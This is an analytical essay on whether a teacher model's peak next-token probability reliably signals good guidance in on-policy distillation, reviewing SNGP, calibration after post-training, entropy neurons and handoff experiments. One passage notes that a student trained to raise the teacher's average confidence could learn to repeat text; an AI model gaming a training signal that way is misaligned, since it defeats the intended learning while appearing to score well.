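Instead of hoping that confidence falls with distance, one can try to build a network in which it does. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue for such distance awareness by considering the worst case. Training shows a model the right answers on familiar inputs, but the answers on unfamiliar ones could be anything. For several standard ways of scoring predictions, they prove that the safest prediction is then

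p = P(familiar) · p_model + (1 − P(familiar)) · uniform

where p_model is the prediction the model would make if the input were familiar, and the last term gives every answer the same probability. With four possible tokens, a familiar-text peak of 0.83 and a 20% chance that the input is familiar, the peak becomes 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.37. To make this adjustment, the model needs an estimate of how familiar the input is.

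Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in the journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, that this strategy is conservative. It assumes that the right answer on an unfamiliar input may be as far as possible from the model's prediction. This would often be too cautious for a teacher, which should still be sure of "4" after a bizarre paragraph ending in "2 + 2 =". A teacher that strictly followed the rule would spread its probability over the whole vocabulary there, which would make its maximum probability a better measure of distance but its guidance worse.

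An ordinary network may also lose the information needed to detect that an input is far from its training data. Suppose every training input has two coordinates, the second is always close to zero, and only the first affects the answer. Nothing in training requires the network to represent the second coordinate in its hidden state. An input with a second coordinate of 100 can then have the same hidden state as a familiar one, and any output layer will give both the same output. This is called feature collapse, and it violates the lower half of the two-sided Lipschitz condition described with the bound.

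Liu, Lin and colleagues' method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), changes two parts of the network. To prevent collapse, it limits how much each weight matrix in the branches of the residual blocks can stretch a vector. After each training step, it estimates this maximum stretch, called the spectral norm, and scales down any matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit. If every branch then has a Lipschitz constant K below 1, each block leaves any two inputs at least 1 − K times as far apart as before, because the branch can't cancel out the whole difference between them.

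This rules out complete collapse but barely constrains the order of distances. With K = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the distance between two inputs could shrink to 0.00024 times its original size or grow to 130 times. Two hidden states 1 unit apart could therefore come from inputs 0.008 or 4,096 units apart. A smaller K narrows the range, but it also brings each block closer to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn. Liu, Padhy and colleagues consider strict preservation of distance impossible in practice, because networks usually compress their inputs, and probably undesirable.

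The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which compares each hidden state h with the hidden states h_i of the training examples:

similarity = exp(−½ ‖h − h_i‖²)

In SNGP, the similarity between an input and a training example is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. SNGP gives each logit a mean and a variance, and the variance rises towards its maximum as the input's similarity to every training example approaches zero. It then averages the softmax probabilities over many samples of the logits, so a high variance makes the final prediction less confident.

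### SNGP on a language task

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested both changes on BERT, an earlier transformer for understanding text. They trained it to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 categories, then tested whether its uncertainty could pick out requests that belonged to none of them:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 |
| With spectral normalisation only | 0.922 |
| With the Gaussian process only | 0.941 |
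| With both (SNGP) | 0.969 |

This is a clear improvement, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. But the theory explains only part of the improvement. In BERT, Liu, Lin and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the pooler, a small layer that turns one token's hidden state into a summary of the sentence. They left the transformer layers alone because they found that these already preserved distance well after pre-training, and that constraining them further might reduce performance. The pooler has no residual connection, so limiting its weights prevents it from stretching distances too much but not from collapsing them.

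In their image classifier, they set the limit on the spectral norm to 6, well above the value of 1 that the proof requires. They say that tighter limits reduced accuracy and that some other mechanism may be responsible for the benefit. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests this by checking whether models that preserve distance better also estimate their uncertainty better, after allowing for changes in accuracy. The effect of distance preservation is hard to separate from that of another mechanism because spectral normalisation changes distance preservation much more than the alternative form of regularisation in the comparison does.

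Even in SNGP, maximum probability isn't the best measure of distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that, on simple two-dimensional data, uncertainty computed from the predicted probabilities depended more on the boundary between the classes than the variance of the logits did. To detect unfamiliar images, they used a score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, because the maximum probability discards that sum.

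Nobody appears to have used a language model built this way as a teacher in on-policy distillation. The text models in the SNGP work are classifiers, as are those in *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection* (2024), which applies the method to transformers that look for manipulative website design. In the distillation paper, Liu and colleagues used existing reasoning models with ordinary output layers as teachers, including DeepCoder-14B for programming.

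Adding the Gaussian process to such a teacher would be difficult. In the 2020 version of SNGP, each class has its own table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers for computing the variance. With 150,000 tokens as the classes, the tables would hold about 157 billion numbers, more than ten times DeepCoder-14B's parameter count. Sharing one table between all the tokens would solve the size problem, but filling it in would still require a pass through the training data, which outside researchers often don't have.

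## Where teacher confidence misleads

Existing teachers have ordinary output layers, and nothing in their training ties their confidence to how familiar a text is. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and the later stages mostly reward good answers. The meaning of the resulting probabilities depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right.

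### Calibration of tokens and of answers

If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. To test a model in the same way, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

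ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into two bins:

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second.

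A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers. Another model might give 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. That model is poorly calibrated, but its confidence ranks the answers perfectly. Liu and colleagues need only a ranking, so poor calibration is a problem for their method only if it also changes the ranking.

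A language model's token prediction is right if that token comes next in the text, even if the answer it gives is false. Pre-training encourages calibration about the next token, because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a student solving 2x + 6 = 10, where the correct solution is x = 2, has mistakenly written "2x = 0, so x =". A teacher with perfect token-level calibration should give "0" a probability close to 1, because text like this nearly always continues that way.

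### Confidence before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that research going back to 2022 found pre-trained models to be generally well calibrated on next tokens, and found that post-training makes their calibration much worse. Post-training refers to the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, and teachers in distillation have usually been through it.

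In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last two columns of the table below come from their counts of right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. A calibrated model should get at most 5% of these answers wrong.

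| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Confident answers wrong before | Confident answers wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The post-trained models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these questions, which accounts for some but not most of the rise in ECE.

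The paper's tables differ on the size of the effect. One table gives 50 confident errors for the pre-trained model and 1,768 for the post-trained Qwen3-8B, while another gives 92 and 924. Confident errors rose sharply in both, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact ratios.

Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models made more confident errors than their pre-trained versions. The chat format in which post-trained models receive questions accounts for about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. Without that format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The pre-trained versions made 63, 92 and 18. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, which doesn't fit these figures well. A teacher's confidence may depend partly on how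 the training software presents the student's text to it.

Huang and colleagues also followed one openly documented model, Tülu 3, through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify.

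| Stage | Confident answers | Share of them wrong | Entropy at the first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 6.8% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8% | 2.82 |
| Preference optimisation | 24.1% | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confidence rose at every stage, and so did the share of confident answers that were wrong. The average answer stayed at about three tokens, so changes in length can't explain much of either increase.

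The DPO loss helps explain DPO's part in the increase. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the other's. The loss falls from 0.313 at m = 1 to 0.007 at m = 5 but never reaches zero, so further training keeps increasing m, even if the model lacks the information to determine which answer is true. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass through the data to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Capping m kept accuracy at 47.6%, but ECE still rose to 0.363.

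Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on mathematics. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers. Its average confidence on AIME'24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. It isn't clear which kind of confidence these figures measure. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and for a 500-token answer that product could reach 0.88 only if the tokens had a typical probability of about 0.9997.

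Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the reward itself. Their proposition is that, without a term encouraging variety, every policy with the highest possible expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. This is too strong. The reward allows a policy to collapse onto one answer but doesn't require it, because when two answers are correct, giving each a probability of 0.5 also produces an expected accuracy of 1.

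Other rewards can reduce the problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, gave good calibration. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5.

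Ma and colleagues have the model write its confidence in words after the answer and train those tokens separately. This reduced the average expected calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method wouldn't necessarily help in distillation, because it calibrates only the written confidence, and the peak probability comes from the reasoning tokens.

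Post-training can also make uncertainty measures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. Its AUROC was 0.78 in pre-trained models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely better than chance. When the researchers resampled answers to questions with confident errors, the post-trained models gave the same false answer every time in 68.4% of cases. The models had written these short factual answers themselves, so the figures may not carry over to a teacher reading a student's derivation.

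### Rankings that change with temperature

Liu and colleagues say that normalising the peaks within each group of candidate tokens removes differences in absolute scale and keeps the relative ranking. But the ranking can depend on the scale of the logits. For example, rescaling the logits can change which of two candidates ranks higher when one leads to a context where two tokens are nearly tied and the rest are negligible, and the other leads to a context where one token is well ahead of ten equal rivals.

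| Context | Logits | Peak at temperature 1 | Peak at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| B | 2, and ten at 0 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

At temperature 1, A has the higher peak because B's ten weak rival tokens together hold more than half of the probability. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between logits. A's gap grows to only 0.2, so its two tokens remain close in probability, but B's gap grows to 4 and its rival tokens lose most of their share. B has the higher peak below a temperature of about 0.83.

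Training that doubled every logit would have the same effect as halving the temperature. Two teachers could therefore rank the tokens identically in every context and still differ in which candidate leads to the context with the higher maximum probability. Miscalibration would not affect that comparison if it changed every maximum by the same increasing rule, such as turning each 0.5 into 0.6 and each 0.6 into 0.75. But the effect of a change in logit scale also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens.

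Normalising within the group doesn't help. The method subtracts the group's average peak and divides by its standard deviation. With only these two candidates, A scores about +1 and B about −1 at temperature 1, and the scores swap at temperature 0.5. The division also removes the size of the difference, since gaps of 0.10 and 0.30 both produce scores of about ±1.

The example also contradicts a remark by Liu and colleagues that peak probability and entropy rank the candidates consistently after normalisation. At temperature 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 in A and 0.79 in B, so the teacher is more confident in A by entropy, even though its peak probability is higher in B.

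### Neurons that adjust confidence

The user sets the temperature, but some parts of a language model also change the scale of the logits from one token to the next. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by studying neurons in the last feed-forward network. Each of these neurons adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the hidden state. A few, called entropy neurons, have unusually long vectors that have little direct effect on the logits, because they point in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

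These neurons act through the final normalisation. Suppose the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, raising the total length from 3 to 5. Normalisation then brings the whole state back to its standard length, so the part that determines the logits, and with it every logit, shrinks to 60% of the size it would otherwise have had. In the equation example, logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the peak probability falls from 0.83 to 0.64.

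(Multiplying the whole hidden state by a constant would have no effect, as the formula for the final normalisation showed. An entropy neuron lengthens the state in one direction only, which turns it away from the token vectors.)

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed on web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

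One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong, which improves calibration on ordinary text. The same paper also describes token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies.

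Later work supports the role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models and found that the entropy neurons stopped working and the models became overconfident. But these neurons may not explain the overconfidence that follows post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights, although how active the neurons are could still have changed.

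A teacher's confidence can change without any change in its preferred token. Suppose two candidates both lead to logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, but after the second, entropy neurons shrink the logits to 60% of their original values. The teacher's maximum probability is 0.83 after the first candidate and 0.64 after the second, though the top token is the same. The lower value might reflect a real risk of error, or only a pattern in the text that was risky in the training data.

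### Low confidence on good text

The low maximum probabilities in Qwen3-8B's own answers are compatible with good calibration. If the next sentence could begin in four equally likely ways, a calibrated teacher should give each a probability of 0.25, however competent it is in the subject. Wang and colleagues call the highest-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often determine which line of reasoning follows.

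Forking tokens seem to matter a lot for learning. Wang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.71 points on AIME'24 and 11.04 on AIME'25. Qwen3-14B gained 5.21 and 4.79 points, and Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse.

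These models learned from the outcomes of whole answers, not from a teacher, so the result may not apply directly to distillation. But if forks are also where a student has most to learn from a teacher, discarding guidance wherever the teacher's maximum probability is low would remove some of the most useful parts.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mainly changes the entropy of tokens whose entropy was already high and barely changes the rest. Post-training could therefore affect a teacher's maximum probability much more at forks than in the middle of words and formulas. Comparisons between candidates at a fork would then depend heavily on the choice of teacher.

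### High confidence on bad text

Repetition can make a model very confident about worthless text. Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2020 that each repeat of a phrase makes another repeat more probable, so a model's confidence in the next token can keep rising as it loops.

Part of the mechanism is a type of attention unit in transformers called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, induction heads raise the probability of "B". This helps with names and with equations that a derivation restates, but it works just as well on nonsense.

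Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by a copy of the same tokens. The model's average entropy fell considerably in the second copy, although several entropy neurons changed their activity there. When the researchers stopped one of these neurons from rising above its average level in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to another 70%. So the neuron had offset only some of the confidence that repetition produced. The experiment used a small, old model and a single repeat, and a reasoning model stuck in a loop may behave differently.

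Averaging the teacher's peak probability over many positions helps even out differences between kinds of token, but it also makes loops harder to notice. Suppose a student writes 1,000 tokens of sound derivation with an average peak of 0.85, then repeats one sentence for another 1,000 tokens with an average peak of 0.99. The average for the whole answer rises to 0.92, so a student trained to raise this average could learn to repeat itself.

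Spelling and syntax also produce high maximum probabilities, whether or not the content is right. Huang and colleagues' list of false answers includes the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. After "*Star Wars* was directed by Guillermo del", a model will assign "Toro" a probability of almost 1, because hardly anything else could follow. Uncertainty about the director affects the first token of the name, and the remaining tokens mostly complete it.

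Predictable tokens can raise the confidence score of a whole answer. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.3 and the three remaining tokens have probabilities close to 1, the geometric mean is about 0.74. With nine remaining tokens instead of three, it would be about 0.89, although the model still gives the whole name a probability of about 0.3. Similarly, a closing bracket in code is predictable even when the function computes the wrong thing.

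### Errors that the teacher continues

The most serious case for distillation is a fluent derivation with a wrong step in it. The teacher may penalise the step and then predict its consequences with confidence, as in the Thinking Machines example about ice cubes in a frying pan. Suppose a student has calculated that five people can sit at a round table in 120 ways, when the answer is 24, and could continue with "So the answer is" or "Wait". After "So the answer is", the teacher's peak for "120" would probably be close to 1. After "Wait", which could lead to the right answer, the peak might be only 0.3, because the student could next point out the rotations, reread the question or start again.

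Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, an October 2026 paper, asked what happens when most of the training text contains errors. They selected problems that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of them with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Some versions updated all the student's weights, while others left them fixed and trained a small added component. They then tested the student on the 30 problems of AIME'24:

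| Training method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trained prefix, standard distillation | −6.7 |
| Trained prefix, teacher also given the solution | −13.3 |
| All weights, forward KL | −10.0 |
| All weights, reverse KL | −10.0 |
| All weights, reverse KL in a standard software library | −8.9 (average of three runs) |

The KL divergence between student and teacher kept falling during training even when accuracy fell. The student's predictions on its own text were getting closer to the teacher's, but it was not getting better at solving the problems. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher conditions only on the student's prefix, so once that prefix contains an error, the teacher's predictions may reinforce the mistaken line of reasoning.

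The same training code improved a weaker student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier school mathematics problems, which makes a simple fault in the code unlikely. But the models and the difficulty of the problems both changed, so this comparison doesn't show that errors in the prefix caused the decline.

The evidence for the decline is also weaker than it looks. Counting three further experiments, accuracy fell in all eight configurations, but the results weren't independent, since the five in the table used the same 30 test problems. The 0.0078 chance of eight independent coin tosses all landing the same way therefore doesn't apply. One problem on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% between evaluations. When Yang and colleagues tested the two models from their own full-weight training runs on AIME'25, both did slightly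 better than the untrained student.

Another of their results counts against the explanation. When they trained an added component to imitate correct reference solutions, which contain no student errors for a teacher to continue, accuracy still fell by 11.7 points. Something else about training on a small set of hard problems may therefore be harmful. They also didn't directly check whether the teacher continued the student's errors, or how confident it was when it did.

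In a separate measurement, Yang and colleagues had a model reword problems and scored each rewording with a reward based on teacher likelihood. The rank correlation between this reward and the student's accuracy was −0.41, so rewordings with higher rewards tended to lead to fewer correct answers. This is a reason not to treat agreement with a teacher as a sign of quality, but the result concerns whole prompts rather than probability peaks within an answer.

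*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, October 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies agents that answer questions with tools, do office work, carry out household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website. The teacher and the student start as the same model, but the teacher also receives written guidance on how to do the task. At each turn, an agent writes some reasoning and then an operation, such as a search or a click.

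Gao and colleagues took 100 student histories from each of the four environments, each containing an uncorrected student error. The teacher either wrote the whole next action or continued one that the student had begun. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, worked out a suitable next step independently and judged the resulting action, and GPT-5.4 decided the uncertain cases.

| Student text kept in the current action | Appropriate, Qwen3-8B | Executable, Qwen3-8B | Appropriate, Qwen3-14B | Executable, Qwen3-14B |
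|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 92.0% | 83.8% | 94.7% |
| Reasoning | 70.7% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Reasoning and half of the operation | 56.2% | 73.2% | 60.2% | 76.0% |

Because the histories were the same in every row, earlier mistakes can't explain the falls. The teacher could usually take a sensible next step despite those mistakes, but much less often once the student had begun the step. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a half-written operation leaves little room to change course. Gao and colleagues didn't test how much worse the teacher does after writing the first half of an operation itself.

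The effect also appeared in training. With the same kind of student histories, students that learned from actions the teacher wrote succeeded 3.6 to 14.4 percentage points more often than students that learned from the teacher's predictions on their own actions. This held for all three models and all four environments.

The teacher's confidence is likely to mislead when the student is partway through writing an operation, though Gao and colleagues didn't measure this confidence. Suppose the student has chosen the wrong product on the shopping site and written "click[Buy". The teacher's guidance may make it clear that the product doesn't meet the customer's requirements. But if the only button beginning with "Buy" is "Buy Now", the teacher will still give "Now" a probability close to 1.

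## How well teacher confidence predicts good guidance

A teacher can be confident about bad text and unsure about good text, but examples don't show how often this happens. Finding out requires measuring both the teacher's confidence and the success of its guidance on the same prefixes. Liu and colleagues did this in the experiment they offer as support for using peak probability as a proxy.

### The handoff experiment

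In this experiment, Liu and colleagues had a student with 1.5 billion parameters start answering AIME problems and stopped it after different numbers of tokens. A teacher with 32 billion parameters, from the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, then finished each answer. They recorded the teacher's peak probability and its completion accuracy, which is how often it got the right answer.

The quality of the teacher's guidance and its peak probability both fell steadily as the student's prefix got longer. The peak probability stayed significantly higher when the teacher continued its own text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student's drift causes this supervision fidelity decay, and that the parallel fall in confidence validates peak probability as a proxy for the quality of guidance.

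The comparison with the teacher's own text suggests that length alone doesn't make the teacher unsure. But the paper reports this comparison only for confidence, and it doesn't specify whether the two models' long prefixes came from the same problems.

The researchers also looked at the teacher's confidence when it took over writing from the student, after about 2,000 and about 14,000 student tokens. Its confidence jumped as soon as it began to write, though by less after the longer prefix. Their plots include the probability of the token actually written, which should rise anyway once the teacher chooses the tokens. The researchers interpret the jump in the maximum next-token probability as a sign that one token can change the teacher's confidence at the next position.

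The jump is also evidence against treating the peak as a measure of good guidance. Suppose the teacher finishes a prefix 100 times and gets 60 answers right. One token after the handoff, 60 of those 100 completions will still end correctly, so the average accuracy can't have changed, yet the teacher's confidence rose immediately. The text was also only one token longer, so it had hardly moved closer to anything familiar. The peak seems to depend heavily on the last few tokens, regardless of who wrote the thousands before them.

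### The curve fitted to accuracy

Liu and colleagues describe the decline with an S-shaped curve. At a prefix length of t thousand tokens, it gives the teacher's completion accuracy as

accuracy(t) = A / (1 + exp(ε(t − t*))) + b

Here b is the floor that accuracy approaches on very long prefixes, A is the total fall, t* is the midpoint of the fall and ε is its steepness. They fitted the curve once to prefixes from the original student and once to prefixes from the student after on-policy distillation:

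| Student | Midpoint t* | Floor b | Total fall A | Steepness ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 7.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| After distillation | 7.04 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

With no prefix, accuracy is about 70% on both curves. They should agree there, because the student plays no part without a prefix. (The paper's main results list 80.83% for the same teacher on AIME'24, so the test conditions may have differed.) With a 14,000-token prefix, accuracy is 48% before distillation and 31% after it.

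Both fitted curves have an R² above 0.997, but a curve with four adjustable parameters can follow almost any smooth decline. The floors are also partly extrapolated, because both curves are still about 7 points above them at 14,000 tokens, the longest prefix Liu and colleagues mention for this experiment.

The paper interprets the earlier midpoint to mean that the region where the teacher can help has shrunk. But the midpoint moved by only 390 tokens, and the paper gives no error bars, even though a single AIME'24 problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

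The lower accuracy on long prefixes is a bigger change, but it is puzzling. In the main results, distillation from a different teacher raised this student's own score on AIME'24 from 24.17% to 45.83%. If the trained student in the handoff experiment improved by a similar amount, its unfinished answers should be easier to complete. Instead, the 32-billion-parameter teacher did worse when continuing from 14,000 tokens of the trained student's text than that student does by itself on the whole test.

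One possible explanation is that the trained student finishes the easier problems in fewer tokens. Only answers at least 14,000 tokens long can supply a prefix of that length, so those prefixes would come mostly from problems the student can't solve. Liu and colleagues don't say how they treated shorter answers. Their own explanation, that training moves the student's text further from what the teacher can handle, is also possible, and the published figures can't be used to distinguish the two.

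Liu and colleagues' analysis predicts an S-shaped fall in the teacher's average peak probability, but they test this by fitting the curve to accuracy instead. That test works only if accuracy and confidence behave alike, which the experiment was supposed to establish.

### What two falling curves can show

Liu and colleagues write that completion accuracy "correlates strongly" with peak probability, but they give no correlation coefficient. Even a high one could be misleading if they calculated it across prefixes of different lengths. Here are four invented prefixes:

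| Prefix | Length | Peak | Completion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.90 | 60% |
| B | 2,000 | 0.80 | 80% |
| C | 14,000 | 0.80 | 20% |
| D | 14,000 | 0.70 | 40% |

The average peak falls from 0.85 to 0.75 between the two lengths, and the average accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. The correlation between peak and accuracy across all four prefixes is 0.32, but at each length, the teacher is less accurate from the prefix where it is more confident.

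Anything that changes with length could produce this pattern. For example, harder problems get longer answers, and difficulty may separately lower the teacher's confidence and its accuracy. Length could still be a useful warning, but one could measure it by counting tokens, without using the teacher's confidence.

Liu and colleagues' method compares candidate tokens at a single position, where the problem and length are the same for every candidate. The relevant evidence would therefore be a correlation between peak and completion accuracy within positions, or at least among prefixes of the same problem and length. The two curves can't show this correlation because each point averages over many prefixes.

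### Completion accuracy in other experiments

The fall in the teacher's accuracy is well supported. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it took over from longer student prefixes, while the student's rose as it took over from longer teacher prefixes, so a long prefix is not harmful in itself.

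Some of this drop in accuracy would occur regardless of the teacher's confidence or familiarity with the text. If the prefix contains the student's whole answer, the teacher has nothing left to write, so accuracy must equal the student's 73.8%. Accuracy therefore has to fall by 12 points between an empty prefix and a complete one. A stronger test of unfamiliarity would be whether accuracy falls earlier or further than the student's mistakes can explain.

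Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained their two teachers to continue student prefixes, with a reward for correct final answers, and then retested them on the same prefixes as before:

| Share of the student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained | 7B teacher | 7B teacher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 54.39% | 46.63% | 49.14% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 50.46% | 40.32% | 44.80% |
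| 50% | 28.91% | 49.88% | 37.08% | 43.36% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 48.56% | 37.73% | 44.34% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 47.68% | 36.51% | 43.83% |

After training, Qwen3-4B completed more than twice as many answers correctly from the longest prefixes as it had before, although it had become worse at solving problems from the beginning. The prefixes were the same both times, so unrecoverable mistakes in them can't explain the original model's low scores. This is good evidence that the original teacher was bad at working from this kind of text. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the teacher's confidence would have revealed the problem.

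Most of Qwen3-4B's decline came in the first quarter of the student's answer. The student was a base model without post-training, and its writing style may have led the teacher to skip its usual long reasoning. If so, style would be the cause of the decline, and distance from the teacher's competent region would grow very quickly at first and then slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also compare each teacher with its own student. They argue that a student continuing its own prefixes would score the same at every prefix length as it does with no prefix, since the result is still a student answer. The base model, as the student, scores 12.49%, so the lead of its teacher, the original Qwen3-4B, shrank from 48.50 points with no prefix to 9.87 with a 90% prefix.

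The argument is correct if every cut comes after a fixed number of tokens and answers that have already ended still count. It isn't exact for cuts at a fixed share of the answer, because the position of the cut depends on how the answer turned out. Suppose half of a student's answers are right and end after 100 tokens, while the other half go wrong at token 60 and continue to token 10,000. A cut at 50% stops the right answers at token 50, where the student still has a 50% chance of success. It stops the wrong ones at token 5,000, where the student has no chance. The student's average success rate after the cut is therefore 25%, compared with 50% from the start. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the teacher's real lead over the student is larger than Zhang and colleagues calculate.

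The same argument partly makes up for the missing test on the teacher's own half-finished answers. If the cuts come after a fixed number of tokens, the teacher's accuracy on its own text wouldn't fall with length, so a fall on student text would have to come from what the student wrote. But if the cuts come after a fixed share of the answer, part of the fall could come from the choice of prefixes.

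### Confidence on answers that fail

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures completion accuracy separately for prefixes of the student's correct and incorrect answers. The student and the teacher are the same Qwen3 model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a reference solution. Across four mathematics datasets, completion accuracy fell markedly as prefixes of incorrect answers grew longer, but it stayed stable or improved on prefixes of correct answers.

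This suggests that the decline has more to do with mistakes than with length or unfamiliar style, since the same network wrote the text and continued it. But sorting answers by outcome automatically produces some of the difference, because the later the point in a wrong answer, the more likely the decisive mistake has already happened.

The paper then uses the teacher's uncertainty to decide where to stop training on incorrect answers. For each answer, it takes the average of the teacher's entropy over all positions up to n:

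H̄_n = (1/n) Σ_k H_k, for k from 1 to n

It averages this quantity separately over correct and incorrect answers. The two curves nearly coincide at first. After their last crossing, the incorrect answers have higher entropy, and the position of that crossing becomes the cutoff for every incorrect answer.

This is evidence that teachers are less confident, on average, when an answer is failing. But the groups may also differ in difficulty, since hard problems produce more wrong answers. A single cutoff for all incorrect answers can also work even if entropy doesn't show where any particular answer went wrong. The method also needs an answer key to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and using peak probability was supposed to make that key unnecessary.

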